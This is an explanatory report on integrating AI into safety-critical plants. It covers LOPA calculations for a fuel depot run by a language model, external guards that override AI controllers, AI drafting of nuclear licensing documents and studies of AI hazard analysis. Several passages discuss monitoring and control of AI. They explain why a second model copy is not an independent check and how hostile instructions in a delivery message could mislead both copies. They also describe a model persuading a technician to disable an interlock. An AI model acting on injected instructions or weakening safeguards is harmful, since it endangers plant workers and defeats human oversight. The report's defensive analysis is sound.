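CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four voluntary principles for plant owners, who should understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether a proposed use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible falsehoods. Simpler predictive models, such as those that look for early signs of pump failure, may run close to the machinery. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, on data that may come from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the plant. If AI controls equipment, they want a person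 in the loop and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

They also tell owners what to demand from suppliers of control equipment:

- explicit details, in the contract, of the AI features in a product;
- a list of the product's software, and information on where its AI models run;
- notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
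- a policy on whether the supplier may train AI on the plant's data;
- the option of running the product on site, without a constant internet connection;
- control over when AI features are on or off.

The supplier will often be an integrator that uses another company's model. It can easily disclose where the model runs, but it may not learn of a fault in the model unless the developer reports it. To run the model on site, the supplier generally has to choose one whose weights it can hold. The most useful demand for safety is an off switch, because the supplier can provide one without the developer's help.

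CISA and its partners illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the company lists is replacing equipment too early. A safety engineer would also want to know what happens if the AI misses a failure after maintenance staff have stopped looking for one. The agencies warn about this kind of dependence elsewhere, but they give no method for determining how much protection a plant needs, although process engineers have had one for decades.

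### The hierarchy of controls

Safety-by-design means removing or limiting hazards through the structure of a system, instead of adding warnings or filters afterwards. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's institute for workplace safety, ranks the available measures. Imagine a fuel depot where a language model reads delivery messages, chooses which tank to fill and decides when to stop. The hazard is that it keeps pumping into a full tank. From best to worst, the owner could

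1. *eliminate* the hazard of a dangerous command, by giving the model no means of starting a pump;
2. *substitute* something safer, such as an ordinary scheduling program;
3. *engineer* a barrier, such as a float switch that closes the tank's inlet valve when the fuel gets too high;
4. *instruct* the technicians to watch the gauges, and the model not to overfill.

A fifth level, protective equipment such as hard hats, has no close counterpart for software. NIOSH explains that the upper levels work better because they depend little on what the people they protect do. In a plant that uses a language model, the upper levels also depend little on how the model behaves. The agencies' advice to consider established technology before AI amounts to trying substitution first.

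AI companies often describe instructions, filters and safety training together as *guardrails*. A roadside guardrail is separate from the car and works the same way whatever the driver intends, and engineers can crash-test it to find what weight and speed it will withstand. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an integrator gives a model, works only if the model follows it, much as a road sign works only if drivers obey it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guardrails inside an AI component from guards outside it, and the strictest version of their approach gives no credit to anything inside. Even a real guardrail only limits the damage after a car has left its lane, so a road engineer would rather straighten a dangerous bend than rely on one.

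The table sorts some common measures for the depot by what they do, whatever their makers call them.

| Measure | Level | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: "never fill a tank above 95%" | Instruct | The model following the instruction every time |
| Output filter that uses a language model | Engineer, but weak | A second model recognising the danger |
| Output filter with fixed rules | Engineer | Correct rules and a correct reading of the fuel level |
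| Permission limit: the model can choose only from approved tanks | Engineer; eliminate, if it removes the dangerous command altogether | Access software that the model cannot change |
| Independent shutdown | Engineer | Its own sensor and valve, and a power supply that the other measures don't share |

### A calculation for the fuel depot

The hierarchy ranks measures but does not show how much risk remains. To find out how much, process engineers use *layers-of-protection analysis* (LOPA). They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails to stop it. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as accurate to about a factor of ten if analysts follow the method's rules. Bridges and Dowell helped to originate LOPA.

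Suppose the depot's model sends a dangerous command once in ten years. An independent interlock, the float switch and its valve, fails one time in 100. A technician, who reads a separate gauge and can stop the pump by hand, fails one time in ten. The expected number of overflows per year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers the technician's figure typical of a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms and training, a plant may be able to claim one failure in 100. HSE also limits the claim for an ordinary control system to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A plant that claims a lower rate has to treat the control system as safety-related and supply the evidence required of such a system.

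A plant may claim no more than that limit, and it needs evidence to claim even that much for a language model. A model that makes one decision an hour makes about 87,600 in ten years. By the rule of three, the depot would need about 263,000 representative decisions without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that the model makes such errors no more than once in ten years on average. The table shows how much the answer depends on this error rate and on the condition of the layers.

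| Situation | Overflows per year | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as assumed | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| The technician relies on the model's report of the fuel level | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Staff sometimes leave the interlock switched off, so it fails one time in ten | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1,000 years |
| The model sends a dangerous command every month | 12 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 83 years |

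The last row is only a rough guide because the interlock would have to act more than once a year, even if the technician stopped nine in ten dangerous commands. When a protective system has to act that often, HSE assesses it by how often it breaks down rather than by the share of demands it misses.

LOPA also takes the severity of the accident as given. In 2005 an overfilled petrol tank at Britain's Buncefield depot led to explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts would have predicted only a pool of burning fuel around the tank, and would have thought it excessive to install the protection that engineers now consider necessary.

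### Which layers earn credit

A layer counts in the calculation only if it is independent, effective and auditable (Chambers, 2016, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*). An effective layer can prevent the accident without any other layer, and an auditable one has records to prove that it can.

A protection layer includes everything that could stop it from working. Bridges and colleagues report that pressure relief valves at several companies' sites failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But staff had accidentally left a hand-operated valve in the same pipe closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it to stay open, and a closed hand valve prevents the relief valve from relieving any pressure. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore decided that a plant with such hand valves must assume one failure in ten until it proves it does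 better or installs something more reliable than a tag.

The technician's check can easily fail to qualify as a layer of protection. Chambers explains that HSE gives no credit if the person relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, operates equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. A plant also cannot count two members of the same shift as two layers. Bridges and colleagues add that most companies they deal with do not test how people respond to critical alarms. The person in the loop that the agencies ask for is therefore a layer that typically reduces the risk tenfold but sometimes does not reduce it at all.

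Suppose the depot adds a filter, a second copy of the language model that reviews each command and catches nine errors in ten in tests. The filter gets no credit as a separate layer because it is not independent of the first copy. If the first copy reads a garbled "tank 12" as "tank 2", the second may well do the same, and hostile instructions hidden in a delivery message could mislead both. If the owner counted the filter as a layer anyway, the 10,000 years would wrongly become 100,000.

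Engineers made similar mistakes long before language models. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that analysed one shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves, as two separate systems. This produced a better figure only because the companies ignored the single logic unit that both halves depended on.

The filter may still be worth having. The depot can treat the model and the filter as one unit and measure how often a dangerous command gets past both. That rate becomes the first number in the calculation, so it will reflect any real benefit from the filter. Bridges and colleagues say that engineers who want credit for partly dependent layers need a more detailed method, such as a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

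Using a different company's model for the filter would help somewhat, but Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of two diverse systems. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and it isn't feasible to test whether two systems fail independently to the required level. There is a much stronger case for crediting a fixed rule that reads its own level sensor with reducing risk. But if the rule runs within the plant's ordinary control system, Chambers notes that the international standard IEC 61511 allows credit for less than a tenfold reduction.

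### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

The depot's float switch is a basic example of what control engineers call the *Simplex architecture*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for systems that contain large AI models. A complex controller normally runs the equipment. A monitor detects when the equipment nears the edge of its safe region, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the equipment crosses it. *ADMITBench* (2026) cites a version for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as they are to an integrator using a closed model.

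Engineers can work out the edge of the safe region without knowing anything about the model. If the depot's pump delivers 900 cubic metres an hour and the valve takes a minute to close, another 15 cubic metres will enter the tank after the switch trips. In a tank 25 metres across, that raises the level by about 3 centimetres. The engineers set the switch at least that far below the highest safe level, with a margin for measurement error, and test it with real fuel or water. The result holds for any model, including updated versions, as long as nobody changes the pump, valve or tank.

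For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *assured guards*, which use no AI to observe the world or act on it. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back. They also suggest changing the product so that such a guard becomes possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need AI to recognise pedestrians.

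A guard that acts too readily causes unnecessary shutdowns. Bridges and colleagues point out that these cost money and add the risk of an accident during restart. Nuclear plants reduce this problem with layers of systems. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts too far, and the shutdown system acts if both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow AI in the lower layers of a similar arrangement to make shutdowns rare. The safety argument would rest on the assured guard in the top layer.

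Another option is to leave a proven controller in charge and let the language model adjust only the controller's settings, within fixed bounds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, rates this as the best trade-off between capability and guarantees. But it also finds that researchers have hardly analysed whether a system stays stable when a language model keeps switching it between modes. Rapid changes between settings might make the pressure swing even if each setting is safe on its own.

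None of these designs has been used much with language models in industry. *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that researchers have tested direct control by such models mostly in simulation or on small-scale hardware. The case for the override is based on the long use of conventional interlocks. This is reasonable because the interlock stays the same when a language model replaces the controller beneath it.

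### Where no safe state exists

An override must be able to put the plant in a safe state. At the depot, closing the valve and stopping the pump is enough. HSE distinguishes such passive actions from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep working to keep the plant safe. Active measures depend on power and other supplies, so the safety argument has to cover those too. A chemical reactor that overheats without cooling still has a safe state, but cutting the power alone will not bring the reactor to it.

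The guard must also be able to recognise danger. A float switch detects a full tank directly, but a self-driving car may need AI to recognise a pedestrian. If the car's guard also uses AI for this, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer consider the guard assured.

Errors in written advice are even harder to catch, because no sensor trips when a language model gives a technician a wrong explanation for an alarm. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" through external checks instead of trying to make the AI itself safe, but they acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for the general office tasks that people now give to language models. An AI-based checker would have to differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable.

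Integrators can make some advice checkable by restricting its form. For example, if a model must give the valves to close before a pump repair as a list of valve numbers, an ordinary program can compare the list with the plant's piping records and find any open route to the pump. *ADMITBench* tests language models in a similar way. The model proposes an action in a set format, and a separate evaluator decides whether the action is admissible and reports the first test it fails. The paper describes this as an evaluation tool, not a protection system for a real plant. Restricting the form of advice also leaves out free-form explanations, which are much of the reason for using a language model.

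Those explanations can weaken layers that the model does not control. Suppose the depot's technician sees a high-level alarm and asks the model whether it is genuine. If the model has already misread the delivery, it may answer that the gauge is faulty. The technician's check is then no longer independent, and the estimated frequency rises from one overflow in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. If the model's answer also persuades the technician to switch off the interlock, the depot can expect an overflow whenever the model errs, which is every ten years. Requiring a second person's key to switch off the interlock would make this less likely, provided that the second person does not consult the same model.

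## Nuclear licensing documents and plant assistants

A nuclear reactor has far more layers of protection than a fuel depot, and the company that runs it must explain in writing why those layers are enough. Several companies now offer AI tools that draft these explanations or search the records that support them. The tools do not operate equipment, but critics argue they could still make reactors less safe.

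### What a licence application must show

In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Guerra and Khlaaf describe how regulators license a nuclear plant in stages: site, design, construction, operation and decommissioning. At each stage, the operator must show that it understands and controls the plant's hazards. In the United States, the operator submits a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC considers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In Britain, the operator writes a safety case.

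Guerra and Khlaaf stress that these documents are a means of getting the people responsible for a risk to understand it. Suppose an engineer has to write that two cooling pumps will not fail together. To justify that sentence, the engineer traces the pumps' power cables, finds that both run through one room where a fire could destroy them, and asks the designers to move one. A language model could copy the same sentence from an earlier reactor's application in seconds without anyone tracing the cables.

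### Tools that draft applications

Getting a nuclear licence can take several years, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged applicants $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft's AI to streamline nuclear licensing* (2025). The article describes a project at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to speed up licensing with Microsoft's AI.

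The laboratory then took part in a demonstration with the Department of Energy, Argonne National Laboratory, Microsoft and the company Everstar. The department has its own process for authorising demonstration reactors, and the partners used AI to turn a safety analysis written for the department into documents for a commercial NRC licence. The National Association of Manufacturers' *AI Successfully Accelerates Nuclear License Application Process* identifies the tool as Everstar's Gordian, built on Microsoft's cloud platform. Gordian did in one day what typically takes weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*. The one day covers only preparing the documents, which an applicant would still have to check.

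In the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, a department spokesperson also says that Gordian needs to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For example, staff might normally keep a coolant between 280°C and 300°C, with a safety limit of 340°C. A draft that gave the operating range as 280°C to 340°C would remove the 40-degree margin. Both numbers would appear in the source document, so a reviewer who only checked that the numbers matched would miss the error.

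The spokesperson also said that Gordian can flag missing or inconsistent information in the source documents that might otherwise go unnoticed through several rounds of human review. The department plans a separate tool for recording and resolving such discrepancies.

Applicants may soon do more of this kind of conversion. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets them use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that they must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Ariane 5's engineers failed to make such a comparison when they reused software from Ariane 4. A tool that converts documents faithfully could carry over an assumption that was true only of the demonstration reactor, so someone has to look for the differences separately.

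Guerra and Khlaaf say the reactor maker Westinghouse trained its assistant, bertha, on the company's own nuclear data. Westinghouse says it worked with the data company Databricks on the underlying architecture, and lists processing licence documents among the uses of its AI. Westinghouse knows its reactors and holds their records, so it is better placed than most integrators to write realistic tests and recognise a wrong answer. Lloyd's Register, which works on safety in shipping, has a project with Microsoft that uses OpenAI's models to draft permit documents for nuclear technology at sea.

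### The regulator's own use

The NRC is trying out an internal generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to help with licensing reviews. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

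The NRC has changed several other things besides its use of AI, so it is hard to tell how much of any time saved comes from AI. It now drafts its safety evaluations earlier and has cut its estimates of review time by at least 15%. For a 30-month review, 15% is four and a half months, so a review could become "months" shorter without any AI. The agency is also rewriting its rules as part of a push to approve new reactors within 18 months (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that the NRC was already reducing review times in 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, the agency would have to compare similar applications reviewed under the same rules with and without AI.

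*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) gives larger figures for a proposed AI-assisted review process, which would save 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. These figures also measure speed and cost, and a review that took half as long would not be worthwhile if it found fewer of an applicant's mistakes.

### NIVA, an assistant for the US reactor fleet

Plants also need to find information in the documents they already have. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), and offers it to commercial plants that are members of these industry bodies.

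World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants. One answers questions using NRC guides, INPO standards, EPRI technical reports and NEI guidance. The other searches *operating experience*, the industry's records of what has gone wrong at plants and how staff dealt with it.

NIVA uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The search uses FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Power Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Has Entered the Nuclear Industry* describes FERMI as a sentence-embedding model, which represents text as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A search for "pump seal leak" can therefore find a record that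 mentions only "water escaping around the shaft".

FERMI is openly available, so outsiders can test it. World Nuclear News does not name the language model that writes NIVA's answers. A plant would need to know which model it is before using a second AI tool to check NIVA, in case both run on the same one.

In October 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn had kept their language models well away from plant operations and that the models report to people. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). Although this separation prevents NIVA from sending a command to a pump, a technician could still read a bad answer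 and repair the pump wrongly.

IEEE Spectrum also reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during 2026 and that "most have taken it". This covers AI tools generally, not only NIVA. Nuclearn alone claims more than 65 US partners, some of which are not existing plants. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants, was an early user of NIVA and took part in a six-month trial before the launch.

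NIVA's role may soon grow. Atomic Canyon planned to begin trials of a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to an NRC symposium, describes the assistant's purpose as producing "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Such a plan is much closer to an operating decision than a list of old reports is.

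Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, reports early tests of a tool from another EPRI project, which answers questions about taking plants out of service. It answered 80% of an expert-written set of questions correctly or partially correctly and got the rest wrong. The figure would be more useful if it separated out the partially correct answers, because an incomplete repair procedure may be more dangerous than none. The tool was a proof of concept, and NIVA may be more or less accurate.

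### Guerra and Khlaaf's argument

Guerra and Khlaaf think that generative AI is unfit for writing licensing documents. They begin with the premise that even the most minute mistake in licensing can have catastrophic consequences. This is too strong as a general rule, because many mistakes are harmless and the regulator or another layer of protection may deal with others. But their argument requires only that some small mistakes matter, such as confusing a safety limit with an operating range.

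Their next premise is that language models make such mistakes. They cite an OpenAI test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50%, and contrast this with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The comparison is weak because the share of quiz questions answered correctly is a different kind of quantity from the probability that a safety system works, and the models are now old. A tool that can look up the relevant document also has an easier task. Gordian's confusion over limits is better evidence because it arose in actual licensing work.

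Guerra and Khlaaf argue that reviewers will struggle to find the mistakes. A model can write text that appears to comply with the regulations but misstates a dose limit or omits something, and automation bias makes even experts likely to trust it. They conclude that checking a draft properly would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the tools were from early 2025.

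Whether using a model saves time depends on the document. Suppose a section takes 80 hours to write and 20 to check. If a model drafts it in one hour, the operator saves time unless checking takes more than 99 hours, about five times as long as before. That seems unlikely for a list of permits, but more plausible for an analysis of how a fire might spread, where the reviewer may have to redo the work to know whether it is right.

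The last premise is that the reasoning behind a document is itself safety work, as it was for the engineer who traced the cables. This part of the argument is the most durable because it does not depend on how good the models are. Even a perfect draft could leave the operator's staff with a poorer understanding of the plant they run. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a 2025 NASA review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, which found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work. Graydon and Lehman warned that such automation could "set the human up to fail".

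This premise applies much more to some tasks than to others. When engineers have already analysed a reactor and only need the results in a different format, they have made most of the discoveries. Reformatting by hand might still expose an error, but so might Gordian's search for inconsistencies. The objection is much stronger when engineers use a model to propose the hazards or to write the argument that the protection is sufficient.

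Guerra and Khlaaf also object on grounds of secrecy. Microsoft said in a proposal that its AI would need "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licensing records. Some knowledge about reactors is also useful for making weapons, and attackers might extract it from a model or tamper with the model's training data. An operator could keep its data away from the AI company by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to secure those computers itself.

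### Replies from the industry and the regulator

The usual reply is that people check the output. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said that subject experts are "there with you the whole time", according to FedScoop. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), Sall says the agency is taking "small steps" because adopting AI too fast could set it back. Experts will certainly catch some errors, but their presence does not show what share they catch, and Guerra and Khlaaf have not measured that share for licensing documents either.

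Developers also make answers easier to check by having their tools cite sources. EPRI's troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, gives the document and page number for its references, displays the text and produces a table of evidence for and against. This is better than an unsupported answer, but it helps less when the tool has missed something. If NIVA finds eight reports about a sticking valve but misses the ninth, which describes the dangerous failure, all eight citations will be correct and none will reveal the omission. The existing keyword search might have missed the ninth report too, so NIVA could still be an improvement.

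The third reply is that the tools have limited tasks. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, a researcher whose team shares its results with the NRC says that people must stay in the loop for anything with serious consequences. But some in government want AI to do more. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a symposium where a US Department of Energy official and other speakers described a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants. A safety argument based on limited tasks would have to change whenever the tasks did.

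### Britain's research and route map

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned two advisory studies from the safety consultancy Adelard, published in March 2026. They do not set rules. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. It lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI and warns that ready-made products will increasingly contain code written by language models.

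The companion study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates risk by how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and whether anyone would notice it. It classes "plausible but wrong" failures as undetectable.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

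Adelard designed this scheme for control systems, and it fits documents less well. The route map puts chat-style assistants that analyse or generate safety documents in its lowest-risk group, because they do not act on the plant. Yet a wrong temperature limit in a safety case could become the setting at which a shutdown system trips. Adelard does warn that AI used in design could have a significant impact if nobody checks its output. A better classification would rate a drafting tool by the most important decision that relies on its text.

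The route map has three overlapping phases. The first lasts one to two years and is for identifying the gaps in current methods. In the second, which runs for up to five years, the regulator would accept the first AI components for less demanding uses. Adelard does not expect operators to be able to justify "generalised AI tools" until the third phase, which covers years three to ten. It judges that the British nuclear industry is still early in the first phase.

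American plants are already using AI assistants, while Adelard is still recommending a survey of what British operators want to use. Both countries favour starting with advisory tools rather than autonomous control. Adelard shares Guerra and Khlaaf's concern that staff may gradually lose safety skills, but treats this as a subject for research rather than a reason to reject the technology.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

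A regulator could test the main claims with an experiment. It would give two qualified teams a reactor design with known flaws, and one team would write the safety analysis from scratch while the other started from an AI draft. The teams would swap methods for a second design, so that differences in skill mattered less. Independent experts would judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

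| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do mistakes survive review? | Serious errors and omissions left in each approved document |
| Does AI drafting reduce the discovery of hazards? | Known flaws that each team finds, and design changes it requests |
| Does AI save time? | Total hours, including checking, corrections and answers to the regulator |
| Do staff still understand the plant? | Their answers to unexpected questions without the tool, repeated after several years |
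| Does NIVA find what matters? | The share of relevant records it misses, compared with the existing search |
| Does AI help the regulator? | The share of planted errors that reviewers find with and without it |

Nobody knows in advance how many errors a real document contains, but two reviewers working separately can estimate the total. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second found half of the errors that the first found, so the second probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so plausible that both reviewers tend to miss them, as Guerra and Khlaaf fear, so the test should also include planted errors of that kind.

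Such a study would also need many AI-drafted sections. By the rule of three, a few dozen sections without a serious error would not show that such errors are rare. Regulators could get larger samples by pooling results across plants and countries, if they recorded which model and version drafted each section.

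## Hazard analyses written with shared models

Nuclear companies mostly use language models to draft and search documents. Researchers have also tried using them for hazard analysis, the earlier step of working out what could go wrong. If the analysis misses a hazard, later stages are likely to miss it too, because engineers design safeguards only for the hazards on the list.

In Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), a human analyst questioned a language model about the possible causes of hazards. Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026) reports that about 64% of the answers contained something useful. Models working alone have done worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios that models wrote for process plants made sense. The safeguards they suggested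 were mostly procedures, which rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each ran STPA unaided. Siddique also reports that performance on Dokas's benchmark, *From hallucinations to hazards*, varied widely between categories of hazard.

### Rating hazards in cars

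Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a larger test from 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for industrial car projects. All concern the same fault, unrequested drive force from the car, but the road, weather, traffic and speeds vary.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5, each received a scenario and three worked examples. They had to describe the hazard and rate how often the situation arises, how badly it could hurt someone, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a grade from A to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

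The best model had a *macro-F1* score of 0.261 out of 1 for the grades. Macro-F1 measures how well a model identifies each grade's cases without including others, and it counts rare grades as much as common ones. The same model chose the right grade in 41.5% of cases. Two engineers who separately reviewed the original ratings agreed about 90% of the time, although reviewing existing ratings makes agreement easier. A few simple rules, such as treating any collision with a pedestrian as severe, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

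Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased the share of hazards they put into QM, among those that experts had graded A, B or C, from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because a hazard in QM gets none of the standard's additional safety requirements. Models also graded some hazards too high. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision, which led to a grade of B, but a model judged the situation uncontrollable, which led to a D.

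Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risk badly. The models usually named the right people at risk, but their descriptions poorly matched the experts' account of how the accident would unfold, with a best score of only 0.20 out of 1. That score may understate how well the models did, because in one published example the experts' text puts the car on a downhill road, while the scenario printed with it mentions no slope.

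SAFARI tells the model which fault has occurred, so it does not test whether a model would have thought of that fault.

### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool designed to make omissions less likely. A language model first lists the controllers in a system and the actions each can take. A conventional program then creates a blank entry for every way in which each action could be unsafe, and the model must fill in the entry or explain why it does not apply. However, if the model leaves out a controller, the program creates no entries for that controller. On three test systems, including an infusion pump, the average number of unsafe actions listed ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4.

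The researchers then ran the tool on a description of itself. It found hazards such as unlogged model calls and a system description altered to steer the analysis. They had derived 29 principles for such tools, 21 about the analysis and eight about the machinery around it. Two Claude models together recovered 18 of the analysis principles and all eight of the others, whereas GPT-4o and its smaller version recovered 12 of the analysis principles and three of the others.

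A stronger model clearly helps, but the scoring has limits. A program looked for keywords associated with each principle, and when the researchers removed the principles from the weaker pair's instructions, its score on the eight rose from three to six. Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier jump to complete coverage with the full instructions disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings. The list of principles also came from an STPA of the same kind of tool, so the scoring does not penalize a model for missing a hazard that the STPA missed.

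### The case against automating safety arguments

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, the NASA researchers whose warning Guerra and Khlaaf cite, looked for evidence that language models are fit to write or assess safety cases. They found 14 relevant works, eight of which tested how well the models performed (*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, 2025).

Some of those tests were quizzes on diagram notation, whose answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce an existing argument or the known objections to one. In one study, a model completely identified more than half of the objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small, came from academic papers and predated the models' training, so the models may have been repeating text from their training data. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody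 has shown that models can do this for full safety arguments.

SAFARI partly addresses this, because its cases came from industrial records. But *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 papers, found that researchers still often rely on small or public examples. Recurring faults in the models' output include missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak safeguards.

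Graydon and Lehman's other objection would apply even if models scored better on tests. Nobody knows how well people supervise a model's analysis, and a tool that saves typing may save little money, because thinking is the expensive part of a safety argument. They also question the usual comparison with an unaided engineer. If a model's strength is supplying common objections, a checklist of them might help an engineer as much.

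These are reasons to demand evidence, but they do not show that AI makes safety arguments worse. They also apply less when a model criticises an argument that an engineer has already written, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues find increasingly common.

### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, tries to calculate how much an AI draft could harm the human review. Siddique calls this harm the *competence shadow*, meaning that what the AI has already written narrows what people look for. The competence shadow has four parts.

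- Reviewers think in the draft's categories. If a draft for a care robot covers collisions and broken parts, they may not consider how a resident with dementia would react to the robot.
- They spend most of their time checking what is on the page.
- They doubt a hazard that they found and the AI did not.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique supposes that an analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects leave the reviewer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of their ability, and the paper multiplies them together:

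0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

The reviewer therefore finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed, instead of 85%. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of the hazards, fewer than the analyst finds alone. The table compares this with other ways of working.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One analyst, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one analyst reviews | 68% |
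| AI does only formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One analyst finishes first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured these effects in safety work. The multiplication is also pessimistic because it assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the time to explore finds 30% as many new hazards, although people usually find the obvious ones first. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size in hazard analysis.

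Some of the comparisons are uneven. The 88% depends on having three analysts, and with one analyst the same formula gives 84%. This is below the 85% that the analyst finds alone, which is impossible if the team keeps everything that anyone finds, so the assumed values are slightly inconsistent. The paper also gives 74% as the minimum share of hazards the AI would have to find for a reviewed AI draft to match the lone analyst, but its own formula puts that minimum at 84%.

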